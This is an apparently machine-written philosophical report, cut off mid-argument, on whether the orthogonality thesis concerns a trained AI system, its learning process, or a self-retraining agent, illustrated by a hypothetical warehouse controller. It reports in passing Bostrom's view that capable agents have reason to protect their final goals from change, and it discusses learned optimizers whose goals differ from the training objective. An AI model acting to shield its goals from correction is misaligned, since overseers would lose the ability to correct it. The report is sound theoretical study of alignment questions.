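# Whether the orthogonality thesis is about a trained AI system or about the system together with its learning process

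## What the orthogonality thesis claims and why training makes it ambiguous

The orthogonality thesis is the claim, in the philosophy of artificial intelligence, that an agent with more or less any level of intelligence could have more or less any final goal. A final goal is one an agent pursues for its own sake, unlike a subgoal, which it pursues because it helps achieve a final goal. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, gave the thesis the wording that later writers discuss. He pictured a graph with intelligence on one axis and motivation on the other, where each point represents a possible artificial agent. His examples include a machine whose only final goal is to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay and one that aims to calculate decimals of pi indefinitely. Writers on AI risk use the thesis to argue against the hope that a sufficiently intelligent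 machine would become benevolent by itself.

Bostrom states the thesis without mentioning learning. But most current AI systems are good at a task only because someone trained them on it, and they may be useless at a different task until someone trains them again. It is therefore unclear whether the thesis, when applied to these systems, is about the trained system, the training procedure, or a larger agent that starts new training whenever one of its subgoals requires a skill it lacks.

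### Intelligence as means-ends skill

Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general", which doesn't include wisdom or moral insight. He borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit of a hedonist who cares about his future pleasures and pains, except those that fall on a Tuesday. This man would choose great suffering on a Tuesday over the mildest pain on any other day. Parfit thinks he is irrational. Bostrom takes no side on that, because the thesis only needs the man to be capable of excellent reasoning about how to get what he wants. Bostrom treats moral facts the same way. Even if some moral truths motivate anyone who fully grasps them, an agent might lack the faculty needed to grasp them and still plan superbly.

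The words "more or less" allow for some exceptions. A very simple system may lack the memory for a very complicated goal, and a mind that can modify itself and urgently desires to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. Bostrom adds in parentheses that an agent could be superintelligent without being good at means-ends reasoning in every domain. A narrowly trained system can therefore be incompetent in one area and still count as intelligent in his sense.

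Bostrom's claim is entirely about logical possibility, and he adds in a footnote that it does not imply that anyone could easily give a superintelligent system a goal of their choosing. Critics do not always address that claim. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) dismisses the familiar story of an AI that turns the Earth into paperclips because the story assumes an absolute separation between intelligence and values. It argues that perception, learning and reasoning all evolved in organisms, and that what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish. This does not seem to refute Bostrom's claim, because how animals came by their intelligence does not settle which agents are possible. It is a stronger objection to claims about how systems acquire their abilities, and some versions of the thesis are claims of that kind once training is considered.

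### The weak and the strong form

A later reference article, *Orthogonality Thesis*, which Eliezer Yudkowsky edited with others, separates two claims that Bostrom's wording combines. It starts from a thought experiment in which aliens credibly offer people a million dollars' worth of new wealth for every paperclip they make. People would have no special intellectual difficulty in earning the money. They would have to estimate how many paperclips a course of action would produce, and search for one that would produce many. If people can manage those two tasks for the reward, an agent that simply wants paperclips should be able to manage them too.

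The weak form of the thesis is that, since making paperclips is a tractable goal, some possible agent pursues it competently. Tractability rules out goals that no agent could pursue, whatever the reward. Yudkowsky's examples are making the number of apples on a table both even and odd, which is contradictory, and making a cryptographic hash of the quantum state of the universe equal zero, which is hopeless to compute. The strong form adds that the agent need not be twisted, inefficient or unusually complicated, and that its thinking involves no difficulty beyond that of the goal itself.

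The strong form then depends on what counts as part of "the difficulty of the goal itself". Yudkowsky counts only the search for outward actions that achieve the outward goal. If agents with some goal *U* had special trouble working out how to stay committed to *U*, or how to design a successor that shared it, that trouble would be evidence against the thesis. This restriction makes the thesis falsifiable, because without it any obstacle to building an agent for *U* could be counted as part of the difficulty of *U*, and the strong form would be true by definition.

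It is unclear whether the need for training comes from the task or from the agent. Learning how to make paperclips looks like part of the task of finding the actions that make them. But another agent may already have the skill, so the need to learn might instead be a fact about the agent.

In the comments under *Orthogonality Thesis* on the site Arbital, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano asked whether an "arbitrarily powerful" agent could be a dumb search with unlimited computing power, or whether the phrase also implied efficiency. Yudkowsky proposed a test: a paperclip maximiser could exist that was, say, 95% as cognitively efficient as any other agent with the same resources, and about as technologically advanced. Christiano had assumed a stricter version, in which the efficiency gap shrinks towards zero as the systems become more sophisticated. They were disagreeing about finished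 agents, and neither mentioned the resources needed to make the agent competent.

Yudkowsky's thesis has the form "there exists at least one possible agent such that…", over the whole space of designs, so it is not a claim about every design. He mentions AIXI-tl, a theoretical model of an ideal agent, which its formula restricts to goals about its own sensory data, such as a reward signal. It could not easily care about diamonds out in the world, but Yudkowsky doesn't count this against the thesis. An agent that cannot take on some goal is therefore not a counterexample.

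### What training does

A modern AI system contains a very large number of parameters, which are numbers that determine its output for each input. As *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) describes, engineers specify an objective and a learning algorithm, and the algorithm, rather than a person, searches for parameters that do well on the objective. The algorithm typically makes a great many small changes to the parameters, each in a direction that improves performance on the objective.

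The training objective is the score or reward that this process raises. The learner is the procedure that takes an objective and some experience (recorded examples, or trial and error in a simulator) and produces a trained system. The trained system is a rule for choosing actions, which researchers call a policy. In the usual picture of training and deployment, the parameters change during training and often stay fixed once the system is in use. *Breaking down the training deployment dichotomy* describes this picture and then questions it.

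Hubinger and colleagues distinguish the training objective from the trained system's goal. After training, the system's outputs depend only on its parameters and inputs, so deleting the objective would not change its behaviour. Their toy example is an agent rewarded for reaching a door in mazes where every door is red. In a maze with blue doors and other red objects, the agent might head for the doors or for whatever is red, since either habit would have earned full reward in training. It might also have no goal in any interesting sense. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle because a person designed it to, not because the cap searches for ways to keep water in. Hubinger and colleagues reserve the word "optimizer" for a system that internally searches for options that score well on some objective it represents. Learners are optimizers in this sense, but the systems they train may or may not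 be.

A planner also fits the orthogonality thesis, though it works differently from a policy that maps situations directly to actions. *Orthogonality is expensive* (2023) describes a pure planning system in which a world model predicts the results of each action, a reward function ranks those results, and a planner picks the plan with the highest-ranked results. If the reward function is replaced, the same planner and world model can be used for the new goal. *Distinguishing claims about training vs deployment* points out that flipping the sign of every score in a game-playing search program would make it very good at finding ways to lose. The chess computer Deep Blue was less flexible because its designers had built in many chess-specific rules of thumb to guide the search, and these would have needed rewriting for it to play intelligently towards another objective. A policy trained directly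 on reward may have no separable reward function to replace, and what it learned for one reward can be very bad for another.

### A warehouse controller

In a hypothetical warehouse, a controller operates the conveyor belts, gates and robot arms. Engineers give a learner a training objective (a point for each parcel that reaches the right chute) and let it practise in a simulator. The resulting trained system sorts parcels very well.

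The engineers then want to free up shelves by combining the contents of half-empty ones. The sorting controller is useless at this because nothing in it compares arrangements of shelves. When the engineers connect it to the shelving arms, it moves boxes as though it were sending parcels to a chute. So they run the same learner again, this time with points for each metre of empty shelf, and get a system that frees shelf space as well as the old one sorted parcels.

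Some time later the company installs another version. This one has a planner, the final goal of getting the day's parcels sorted, and permission to start training runs itself. One morning a gate jams and sorting stops. The controller doesn't know how to repair gates. Its planner compares the predicted outcomes of waiting for a technician, sending parcels the long way round, and running the learner on gate repair in the simulator and then using the result. Repairing the gate is a subgoal, because a working gate matters to this controller only for getting parcels through. Whether the training run is the best choice depends on the time and resources it would take.

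Bostrom's account allows for such a case but doesn't describe it. He expects many kinds of agent to seek cognitive enhancement as a subgoal, because better reasoning helps with most final goals. He expects them to revise their subgoals routinely as they learn more, but to have reason to protect their final goals from change. He also notes that an agent has no general reason to acquire abilities that are useless to it or that take more time and effort than they are worth.

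### Three readings of the thesis

Technical definitions of an agent differ on which part of the warehouse system the thesis is about. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent, roughly, as a system that would change its policy if its actions came to have different effects. If someone altered a heater so that it cooled the room, the thermostat would carry on as before, so it fails the test. But if its designers had known about the change, they would have made a different thermostat, so the thermostat together with the process that created it passes. The paper reaches a parallel conclusion about reinforcement learning, which is training by reward: the training process counts as an agent, and the frozen policy it produces generally does not. By that test, the sorting controller is not an agent, but the learner together with its simulator is part of one.

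*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026), by contrast, uses "agent" to mean what training produces. It defines the core of a training algorithm as a map from an initial agent and a dataset to an agent. This agent is richer than the frozen sorter because it supplies a policy for each of many possible environments. Neither definition was meant to interpret Bostrom, and his requirement of skill at means-ends reasoning does not specify whether the skill must belong to the trained system alone or to the system together with its learning process.

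The map from objective and data to trained system is still convenient as notation. Let *g* stand for any tractable goal and π for a trained system, and let C(π, *g*) mean that π pursues *g* competently. For a learner *L*, let *L*(*g*) be the system that *L* produces when run on an objective for *g* with suitable experience. The thesis then has three readings.

On the trained-system reading, for every goal there is a trained system that pursues it well:

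∀*g* ∃π C(π, *g*)

The sorter's failure with the shelves does not count against this, because a different system frees shelf space.

On the learner reading, there is one learner that yields a competent system for every goal:

∃*L* ∀*g* C(*L*(*g*), *g*)

Here the same procedure has to do for sorting, shelving and everything else, although the systems it produces may have nothing in common.

On the self-retraining reading, for every final goal there is an agent that can become competent at whatever subgoals serve it. Let F(*a*, *g*) mean that agent *a* has *g* as its final goal, S(*s*, *g*) that achieving the tractable subgoal *s* would help with *g*, and R(*a*, *s*) that *a* can become competent at *s* by starting and directing training, without losing its final goal:

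∀*g* ∃*a* [F(*a*, *g*) ∧ ∀*s* (S(*s*, *g*) → R(*a*, *s*))]

The gate is one such *s*. The controller doesn't need to be able to repair it now, as long as it can gain that ability and still aims to sort parcels afterwards.

These formulas express the weak form. The strong form adds that there is no difficulty beyond the goal's own, and stating it requires deciding whether a training run is part of that difficulty. The formulas also leave out the lower levels of intelligence on Bostrom's graph and cover only whether competence is available for every goal, which is the part people dispute.

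The learner reading implies the trained-system reading, since for each goal *g*, *L*(*g*) is a system of the required kind. The reverse does not hold, because each goal might need its own learner, or a competent system for some goal might be possible even though no learner would find it. An agent with a universal learner would have most of what the self-retraining reading requires, but it would also have to keep its final goal through the retraining, which the learner reading does not guarantee.

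All three are easy to confuse with the much stronger claim that a single trained system can pursue any goal it is given, ∃π ∀*g* C(π, *g*). The LessWrong version of *Orthogonality is expensive* calls the ability to switch between arbitrary goals while operating orthogonality at runtime, and the possibility of building a system for any goal orthogonality in design. It questions only orthogonality at runtime. When someone shared the post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a commenter objected that the thesis he knew had its quantifiers in the other order, so that for any goal there exists a possible AI that will try to carry it out. Another replied that in this order the thesis is trivially true, because it requires only that such an AI is physically possible, and that people who argue from the thesis usually need a stronger claim.

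They often need a claim about how developers build systems. *The orthogonality question is an engineering question* proposes asking, for a specific goal, whether anyone could realistically create a general intelligence that has it. *Distinguishing claims about training vs deployment* discusses a related assumption, which the researcher Ben Garfinkel had named the process orthogonality thesis. It is the claim that one part of the development process makes a system intelligent, another part gives it its goals, and each can vary greatly without much affecting the other. One has to judge this claim separately for each way of building AI. It looks right for the game-playing search, whose scores anyone can flip. It looks much less so for the warehouse learner, where one training run on one objective produced both the sorter's skill and whatever goal it may have. A person could accept all three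 readings of the orthogonality thesis and still reject process orthogonality for the warehouse learner.

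## The view that the agent is the trained system

The main reason to think that the orthogonality thesis is about trained systems is that it concerns which agents are possible, and how an agent would have to be produced doesn't affect whether it is possible. If the warehouse engineers copied the parcel-sorting controller onto a new machine and deleted the learner, the simulator and every record of the training run, the copy would sort parcels exactly as well as the original. It would sort equally well if a faulty disk had produced the same parameters by chance, because the training run only explains how the parameters came to exist. It also doesn't matter to the thesis whether each goal needs a different system.

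*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* takes the opposite position about origins and calls evolved intelligence "inherently value-laden". Something similar may well be true of the sorter, which learned about parcels but not shelves because only parcels earned it points. But the trained-system reading requires only that for each goal some possible system has the knowledge that suits it, so that knowledge need not be neutral between goals. Value-laden intelligence would be a problem for this reading only if intelligence always came with the same few values, and engineers, unlike evolution, can choose what earns points.

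### Armstrong's argument

Stuart Armstrong's *General Purpose Intelligence* (2013) gives the most detailed defence of the existence claim. Armstrong thinks the word "intelligence" has too many connotations, so he uses it to mean efficiency. He defines an AI as an algorithm, running on some device, that shows "an ability to achieve goals in varied and general situations", and he counts neural networks as AIs. His test for having a goal, which he admits is informal, is whether the agent brings about similar outcomes from very different starting positions. If it ends up making ice cream whatever the circumstances, making ice cream is one of its goals.

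Armstrong thinks the thesis is false if taken literally. He repeats Bostrom's point about agents that want to be stupid, and adds that it is hard to see how such an agent could have become intelligent. An agent also couldn't function if describing its goal took five planets' worth of material, or if checking the goal took twenty years each time. So he excludes goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence and goals so complex that they cripple the agent. His claim is about possible states, and he doesn't try to show that one agent's intelligence and goals can vary freely over time. Since anyone can make an agent less intelligent, he only needs to argue about highly intelligent agents. His restricted thesis is that "High-intelligence agents can exist having more or less any final goals", apart from the excluded ones.

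A reader of the 2012 draft, *General purpose intelligence*, had a mathematical reason for restricting the thesis further. If a goal is an ordering of world states, there are uncountably many goals but only countably many finite descriptions, so almost all goals are impossible to write down, let alone build into an agent. The reader suggested instead defending an "Upscalability thesis", the claim that if an agent can have a goal, a significantly more intelligent agent can have it too. The more intelligent agent could be a separate system, so this thesis also fits the trained-system reading.

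Armstrong's argument starts with agents that have no practical limit on their computing power. One can pair any measurable goal with a reward signal, and a theoretical agent such as AIXI would pursue that signal extremely well. Nobody could build such an agent, but Armstrong imagines giving it a goal *G* and the task of designing and training an AI that could exist in our world and would achieve *G*. It would produce the limited agent that is most effective at *G*. It doesn't matter that the designer is impossible, because the agent it designs is an ordinary physical system, and the thesis only requires that agent to be possible.

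Armstrong then lists what someone who denies the thesis has to believe about at least one goal *G*:

- No efficient algorithm with goal *G* can exist in the real world.
- A designer with goal *G* and unlimited intelligence, time and resources would fail to design one.
- A highly motivated human society would also fail, even with a million years and huge resources.
- A wealthy human society that badly wanted to achieve *G* itself could not do so. (Here Armstrong treats the society as the algorithm.)
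- Any alien society would fail in the same ways.
- No pattern of reinforcement learning would train an efficient agent to follow *G*.
- No evolutionary or environmental pressures would produce one.

He calls these claims extraordinarily strong, and thinks the one about a society pursuing *G* itself conflicts with everything we know about human nature. He says the later claims all follow from the claim that no efficient algorithm can exist, and he includes them to show how strong it is.

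In the item about reinforcement learning, training is one way to show that an agent is possible. If some pattern of rewards would produce an efficient agent with goal *G*, then such an agent is possible and, on the trained-system reading, the thesis holds for *G*. If no pattern of rewards would, the thesis could still hold for *G*, because a programmer might write the agent by hand or evolution might produce it.

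### What the unlimited designer proves

One commenter on *General purpose intelligence* thought the list looked stronger than it was. The claims would be strong if they were about a goal chosen in advance, but the denier only has to say that they hold for at least one goal, which is a "massive disjunction". If there were a million candidate goals, each with an independent one in 100,000 chance of being an exception, there would almost certainly be at least one exception. The thesis says "more or less any", so it allows a handful of exceptions, and a serious denial needs a whole class of them. In Armstrong's draft, the weaker rival to his thesis about superintelligence is that there are "some goals" no superintelligence of human design could have. The published paper changes this to "large categories of goals".

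A larger problem is that the designer argument does not establish the "high-intelligence" part of the restricted thesis. Let *B* be the set of agents that fit within some fixed budget of matter, energy and memory, and let *V*(π, *g*) measure how well agent π achieves goal *g*. The designer chooses

π\*(*g*) = arg max *V*(π, *g*), over all π in *B*

which is the agent in *B* with the highest score on *g*. If the budget allows only finitely many programs, there is always a highest score. But that is true of every measurable goal, including hopeless ones such as making a hash of the universe's quantum state equal zero. The best limited agent for that goal may do no better than one that acts at random. So the designer argument shows that there is a best limited agent for *G*, and leaves open whether the best is any good.

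The Arbital thought experiment in which aliens pay people for paperclips helps to close this gap. If people could make a great many paperclips for money, then a limited system (the people, with their tools and their motive) is already competent at making them. If the designer's budget is at least as large as theirs, the designer's best agent must do at least as well. Together, the two arguments support the weak form for every goal that people could achieve if paid enough, which is a very wide range.

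The strong form, which asserts that an agent can want *g* for its own sake without any loss of efficiency, is harder to establish. By definition, no other agent in *B* is better at *g* than π\*(*g*), whatever that other agent wants. But the designer selects for results, so it might select an agent that pursues *g* only as a means to something else. Armstrong's ice-cream test would still count *g* as one of that agent's goals. Someone who thinks that having a final goal depends on what the system represents and searches for internally would not, and for that person the designer does not establish the strong form.

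It also doesn't follow that the best limited agent for one goal is as capable as the best limited agent for another. Their scores are on different scales, such as parcels sorted and metres of empty shelf, and the argument includes no comparison between them. Suppose two controllers each have 100 gigabytes of storage. One's goal is to get parcels into the right chutes, which takes a few kilobytes to state. The other's goal is to make the warehouse match a 40-gigabyte catalogue of every object's position. The catalogue is not complex enough for Armstrong to exclude it, but it leaves that controller only 60 gigabytes for all its knowledge of gates, vans and customers. A defender of the strong form could reply that storing the catalogue is part of the goal's difficulty, which seems fair. Even so, the catalogue controller would probably be the less intelligent of the two.

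Whether this matters for Bostrom's wording depends on how one reads "more or less any level of intelligence". In the comments on Arbital, Christiano noted that the phrase could exclude the very highest levels, though he thought Bostrom meant only to exclude low ones. He accepted that agents with unlimited computing power are probably orthogonal, but pointed out that this does not address efficiency. He also suggested ways some goals might take more resources to pursue. Useful algorithms might be good at optimising sensory signals, so an agent would have to use a constant fraction of its resources to redirect them towards goals out in the world. Or a large agent might need constant effort to stop its internal processes from promoting their own spread, and an agent that simply wanted influence could put less effort into this.

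Christiano offered these as possibilities, without evidence that they occur. If one of them held for every agent in *B*, the designer could not avoid it, and the best agent for an affected goal would be less efficient than the best agent for a more convenient one. That would count against the strong form but not the weak form. Christiano didn't expect a small efficiency gap to be catastrophic. In his toy model, two projects compete, and the productivity of each varies randomly by about a factor of two. A project with a 5% handicap still has about a 48% chance of being more productive than its competitor.

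### Building for any goal and switching between goals

Armstrong also argues about which agents people could build. He considers the thesis trivially true for planners with a replaceable scoring formula, but grants that neural networks are not like this, so he needs other arguments for them. In one of these, he supposes that people could build an Oracle, a superintelligent AI that accurately answers questions about the consequences of different decisions. They could connect it to a human-level AI with goal *G*, which would ask about the results of its possible actions and choose the one that best achieved *G*. The combination would be a superintelligent system with goal *G*, so a denier must also hold that Oracles are impossible. (This assumes that the human-level AI can find good plans to ask about. If it only compares actions it thought of itself, it may never ask about the best one.)

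The Oracle system would be orthogonal at runtime as well as in design, because engineers could give its human-level part a new goal during operation and the same Oracle would serve it. The sorter can't switch goals this way. The Oracle argument therefore proves more than the trained-system reading requires, but only by assuming a component that can serve any goal.

The post that introduced these terms argued that full flexibility at runtime takes too many resources to be the normal case. A reader replied that orthogonality in design had always been the core of the thesis. The original texts mostly support this reply, since both Bostrom and Yudkowsky make claims about which agents are possible. The best evidence for a runtime reading is Bostrom's phrase that agents can "freely vary" along the two axes, which might suggest one agent changing its goal. But the phrase could also describe differences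 between agents whose goals never change.

The trained-system reading is easy to defend partly because it claims so little. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* says that people move, without noticing, from a safe claim about what is theoretically possible to the claim that we should expect almost no relationship between intelligence and motivation. A commenter on *General purpose intelligence* compared the space of all possible minds to the space of all arrangements of a person's molecules, which tells you very little about what that person's children might be like. In the draft itself, Armstrong expected that the thesis would "have pretty much collapsed" by the eve of the first AIs, because people would know much more about which goals were likely, even though an AI with any goal would remain possible in theory. Even if the trained-system reading is true, one can't use it to predict what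 a particular training run will produce.

### When a trained system counts as an agent

For convenience, this report has so far described a trained system as if it were an agent with a goal. Reinforcement learning researchers usually talk this way too, but the habit is older than deep learning and did not come from finding plans inside trained networks. Training produces a policy, and calling that policy an agent suggests, without evidence, that it plans towards something.

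A policy might plan, for example by running a small search that looks three moves ahead and picks the move whose predicted result best matches a goal it represents. It could also be a large collection of habits that happened to earn reward. Both could perform equally well in training, so one has to investigate how a policy works before attributing a goal to it. Knowing the training method is not enough, because a network trained by reward may not plan, and one trained only to predict text may.

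The formula ∀*g* ∃π C(π, *g*) requires only competence, so a policy with no goal at all could satisfy it, whereas Bostrom's thesis is about final goals. By Armstrong's ice-cream test, the sorter has a modest goal, since parcels that start anywhere on the belt end up in the right chute. But the range of starting positions is narrow, and if a gate jams, the parcels stop arriving and the sorter does nothing to get them moving again. Someone who holds the trained-system view should therefore read the thesis as requiring π to have *g* as its final goal as well as being competent at it. For a trained network, having that final goal has to be shown separately from competence.

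A policy is a mathematical function, and it doesn't pursue anything while it is stored on a disk. The agent might instead be the policy running repeatedly in some setting, together with sensors that supply its inputs and machinery that carries out its outputs. The sorter, for example, moves parcels only once the engineers connect its parameters to cameras and gates and run the policy ten times a second.

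The setup that runs a policy can also change what the policy is able to do. If a policy can write notes and read them back at the next step, it may carry out a plan too long for any single step, which it could not do without notes. So "the trained system" should mean a policy together with the setup that runs it, and the formula becomes ∀*g* ∃π ∃*e* C(π, *e*, *g*), where *e* is that setup. This is still a claim about what exists after training, as long as the setup doesn't change the parameters. Running continuously in a setup doesn't prove that a policy plans, since a thermostat runs continuously and doesn't plan.

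### Whether a set of specialists is intelligent enough

Even if one accepts all this, satisfying the thesis with a collection of specialized systems can seem like cheating. An enormous table listing the right move for every situation could in principle handle any one narrow task, but few people would call the table intelligent. Bostrom requires skill at planning and means-ends reasoning in general. Armstrong requires success in varied situations, and his "human level AI" must manage any task at least as well as an average human, while the sorter manages only one. Gershman (2025), in *Subjective functions*, adds that human intelligence is adept at creating new objectives on the fly and suggests that this may be an important characteristic of human-like intelligence. A system that can only pursue the objective of its training run would lack this ability.

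Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, responds to a related argument. Müller and Cannon distinguish instrumental intelligence, which is skill at achieving the goals one has, from general intelligence, which includes reasoning about goals and ethics. They argue that the paperclip catastrophe requires only instrumental intelligence, whereas a superintelligence could also reason about its goals, which would be enough to avert the catastrophe. Häggström replies by distinguishing final goals from subgoals. Working out which subgoals serve a final goal is a hallmark of intelligence, so a superintelligent AI would probably reflect on its subgoals a great deal, but this need not lead it to abandon its final goal. This is a good defence of the thesis, but it creates a difficulty for the specialists, because the sorter cannot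 choose subgoals at all.

A defender could respond by lowering the standard for intelligence. *On the Definition of Intelligence* (2025) describes a system with fixed parameters that cannot learn anything new, and counts it as intelligent within its domain. It treats the speed of acquiring skills, which François Chollet's measure of intelligence emphasises, as a separate dimension. But it also allows systems that rely heavily on memorisation or exhaustive enumeration to qualify, so the enormous table might count as intelligent too, and the worry about it would remain.

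It seems better to keep the high standard but apply it to an agent's abilities rather than its final goals. An agent with a single final goal can still pursue it in many situations and by many different means. Imagine a parcel controller that can repair gates, reroute vans, argue with customs officials, forecast the Christmas rush, and clear shelves whenever that helps get parcels through. By Armstrong's standard it is generally intelligent, even if nobody could ever make it care about shelf space for its own sake.

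The thesis requires that such an agent be possible for each goal. Gershman's observation fits this answer if the new objectives are subgoals. If they are new final goals, creating them is a feature of human-like minds that other intelligent agents may lack. The unlimited designer can also meet the higher standard. If the score *V*(π, *g*) covers a wide range of situations, the designer will choose an agent with broad skills wherever those skills improve the score.

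This answer creates difficulties for the view that the agent is the trained system. The sorter is no longer an example of the kind of agent the thesis describes, only of how training can produce competence at one task. A system with limited memory also can't store a practised skill for every situation it might meet. When an unfamiliar make of gate jams, the parcel controller must either plan well enough to work out the repair or learn how to do it. The best agent in *B* may therefore be one that keeps learning after the designer switches it on. It would still be a possible agent with goal *g*, so this would not refute the thesis. But its competence would depend on a learning process that is still running, so the engineers could not delete that process as they deleted the sorter's.

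## The view that the agent is the learner

A controller that must keep learning after its designer switches it on suggests that the thesis could instead be read as a claim about the learning process. If the controller can handle an unfamiliar gate because of that process, then the process may be the intelligent part, and the controller's skills on a given day are only what the process has produced so far. On this reading, it hardly matters that the sorter is useless with shelves, because the same learner also produced the shelf system, and engineers could just as well have rewarded it for repairing gates or stacking boxes by colour.

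This is close to how people judge intelligence in each other. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, observe that Garry Kasparov would still be a formidable player if the rules of chess changed, while Deep Blue would be useless until people reworked it. They also ask whether a young child is as intelligent as an adult, since the child learns quickly but makes mistakes an adult would know to avoid. They think the answer depends on the time allowed. Solving a hard problem immediately takes experience more than intelligence, and solving it eventually may take very little of either, because trying a vast number of solutions might work. On this account, intelligence is the ability to learn as fast as the problem permits.

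### A score for a whole lifetime

Legg and Hutter informally define intelligence as what "measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". To make this exact, they describe an agent π and an environment μ that take turns. In each cycle the environment sends an observation and a reward from 0 to 1, and the agent responds with an action. The agent is a rule that gives the probability of each next action for every possible history of observations, rewards and actions. Since the history grows with every cycle, the rule can respond to a mistake in cycle 3 by acting differently in cycle 4. So π can be a learner, and need not be the fixed product of a training run.

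The reward is there to give the agent a goal. Building the goal in would limit each agent to one goal, and even a dog or a cat could not understand a goal explained in words. Instead, the agent always tries to get as much reward as possible, and the environment determines what earns it, much as an animal that wants treats may have to learn whatever trick its trainer has in mind. Researchers can then test one agent on any goal by changing the environment.

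An agent's value in an environment is its expected total reward:

V(π, μ) = expected value of (r₁ + r₂ + r₃ + …) ≤ 1

where rᵢ is the reward in cycle *i*. The sum starts with the first cycle, so it includes the time when the agent is still making beginner's mistakes. Legg and Hutter compare an agent that quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 per cycle with one that explores for 80 cycles, averaging 0.2, and then earns 1.0 per cycle. After 100 cycles the first agent has about 90 and the explorer has 36. The explorer draws level at cycle 640, and after 1,000 cycles it leads by 936 to 900.

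Which of the two agents is better depends on how much early reward matters. Legg and Hutter wanted a definition of intelligence that doesn't depend on a chosen discount rate, so they admit only environments whose total reward never exceeds 1. Their example of the two agents doesn't yet assume this limit. Under the limit, each environment's reward schedule determines how much early reward matters. If a warehouse gives a reward of 0.1 for correctly sorting each of the first ten parcels and nothing afterwards, a learner that needs ten parcels to learn the task scores zero, however well it sorts later.

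The overall measure adds up these values:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ), over all μ in *E*

*E* is the set of environments that satisfy the limit on reward and that a computer program can describe. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Each extra bit halves the environment's weight. The weights can't all be equal because there are infinitely many environments, and Legg and Hutter favour simple ones because they regard a preference for simple explanations as part of intelligence. For example, someone who sees 2, 4, 6, 8 expects 10 next, although a more complicated formula fits the same numbers and gives 58.

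AIXI, which Marcus Hutter devised, is roughly the best possible learner by this standard. Hutter's rule for choosing the action aₖ in cycle *k* is:

aₖ = arg max(aₖ) Σ(oₖrₖ) … max(aₘ) Σ(oₘrₘ) [rₖ + … + rₘ] · ξ

ξ = Σ 2^(−ℓ(q)), over all programs *q* with U(q, a₁…aₘ) = o₁r₁…oₘrₘ

Here *m* is the last cycle of the agent's life, oᵢ and rᵢ are the observation and reward in cycle *i*, *q* is a program that might be generating the environment, ℓ(q) is its length in bits, and U is a universal computer that runs it. AIXI considers every program that would have produced exactly what it has seen so far, and gives shorter programs more weight. It then works out which action leads to the most reward over the rest of its life, assuming it also chooses well later. *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012) presents AIXI as the first complete theory of an optimal agent in an unknown but computable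 environment.

AIXI has no separate training phase before it starts work. The same formula selects every action, from the clumsy first one onward. Its design also includes nothing specific to parcels or shelves. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* describes it as a theory without adjustable parameters, which assumes only that a computable process generates the environment. It would learn to sort parcels if it got points for that, or to clear shelves if it got points for shelf space. This is very nearly the learner reading, with the same *L* for every *g*. However, no computer can run AIXI, and *The General Theory of General Intelligence* (2021) calls even the bounded version, AIXI-tl, "completely unrealistic to compute".

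### Chollet's definition

Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) distinguishes the learner from its product more sharply. He describes an "intelligent system" that generates a "skill program", which then handles the task. In one example, the intelligent system is a training algorithm for games, and the skill program is the network it outputs after training on one game. Chollet attributes skill to the program and intelligence to the system that generates it, and he calls skill "merely the output of the process of intelligence".

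Without some of its indices, his formula is:

I = average over tasks *T* of [ω · θ · Σ p(C) · D / (P + X)]

The researcher chooses the scope that the tasks come from. θ is the level of skill that counts as solving a task, and ω is the value of reaching it. The sum is over every curriculum *C* (a sequence of practice) that brings the system to that level, and p(C) is the probability of *C*. *D*, the generalization difficulty, is the share of a good solution that the system can't get from its starting knowledge together with the simplest solution to the practice cases. *P* is the share of a good solution already in the system's starting knowledge, and *X* measures the relevant new information it received in practice.

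Dividing by P + X lowers the intelligence score when skill comes from built-in knowledge or extensive practice. If the warehouse engineers wrote all the sorting rules by hand, the sorter might be as good as the trained one, but the system that generated it would get a very low score. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) finds the same idea in the psychologist Herbert Woodrow's phrase "the capacity to acquire capacity", which emphasises the efficiency of training over its results.

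*Intelligence as Useful Structure* (2026) gives a good reason not to conclude that a system has no intelligence once it stops learning. It defines acquisition efficiency as the useful structure a system gains, divided by the work it dissipates while learning. A deployed system that has stopped learning gains no structure, so its current acquisition efficiency is zero, but it keeps the structure it has already acquired and its intelligence is not zero. Such a system can also meet Bostrom's standard, because a system that plans superbly is skilled at means-ends reasoning even if it never learns anything more. A defender of the learner view can say that the capacity to learn is the more interesting property, but not that a system that has stopped learning has no intelligence for the orthogonality thesis to be about.

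Chollet's definition also leaves out final goals, so a learner could score very highly on his measure without wanting anything. He assumes that the intelligent system has the "goal" (his quotation marks) of generating skilled programs, but says he doesn't try to model why it would pursue that goal. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) likewise notes that the definition doesn't depend on whether a system sets its own goals.

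### Process orthogonality

The learner view therefore needs an explanation of how goals get into what the learner produces. The most direct explanation is the process orthogonality thesis, according to which separate parts of development supply intelligence and goals. In his post on claims about training and deployment, Richard Ngo allows the two subprocesses to run at the same time, but requires that the level of intelligence and the choice of goals can both vary greatly without significantly affecting how well either subprocess works.

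Ngo thinks the orthogonality thesis is true of AIXI, whose intelligence comes from simulating all possible futures, which is useful for any reward function. He finds it much less plausible for ordinary machine learning. Even if a trained system adopts the training objective exactly, that objective has to be one that can induce intelligent behaviour, and a system trained on a very simple task will never acquire complex skills. The training data also affect both the system's intelligence and its goals, since some goals can't be instilled with data that are too limited.

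Suppose the warehouse engineers award a point for every minute that gate 4 stays shut. The learner soon produces a system that keeps gate 4 shut and can do nothing else. On the trained-system view, this run has failed to combine high intelligence with that goal, so an example has to come from elsewhere. On the learner view, the run does combine them, because the learner is as capable as it was when it produced the sorter, and it found all the skill that the goal required. This makes the learner view attractive, since an agent can have a trivial goal and still be highly capable. But the
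 argument works only if the learner itself counts as having the goal of keeping gate 4 shut, which is far from obvious.

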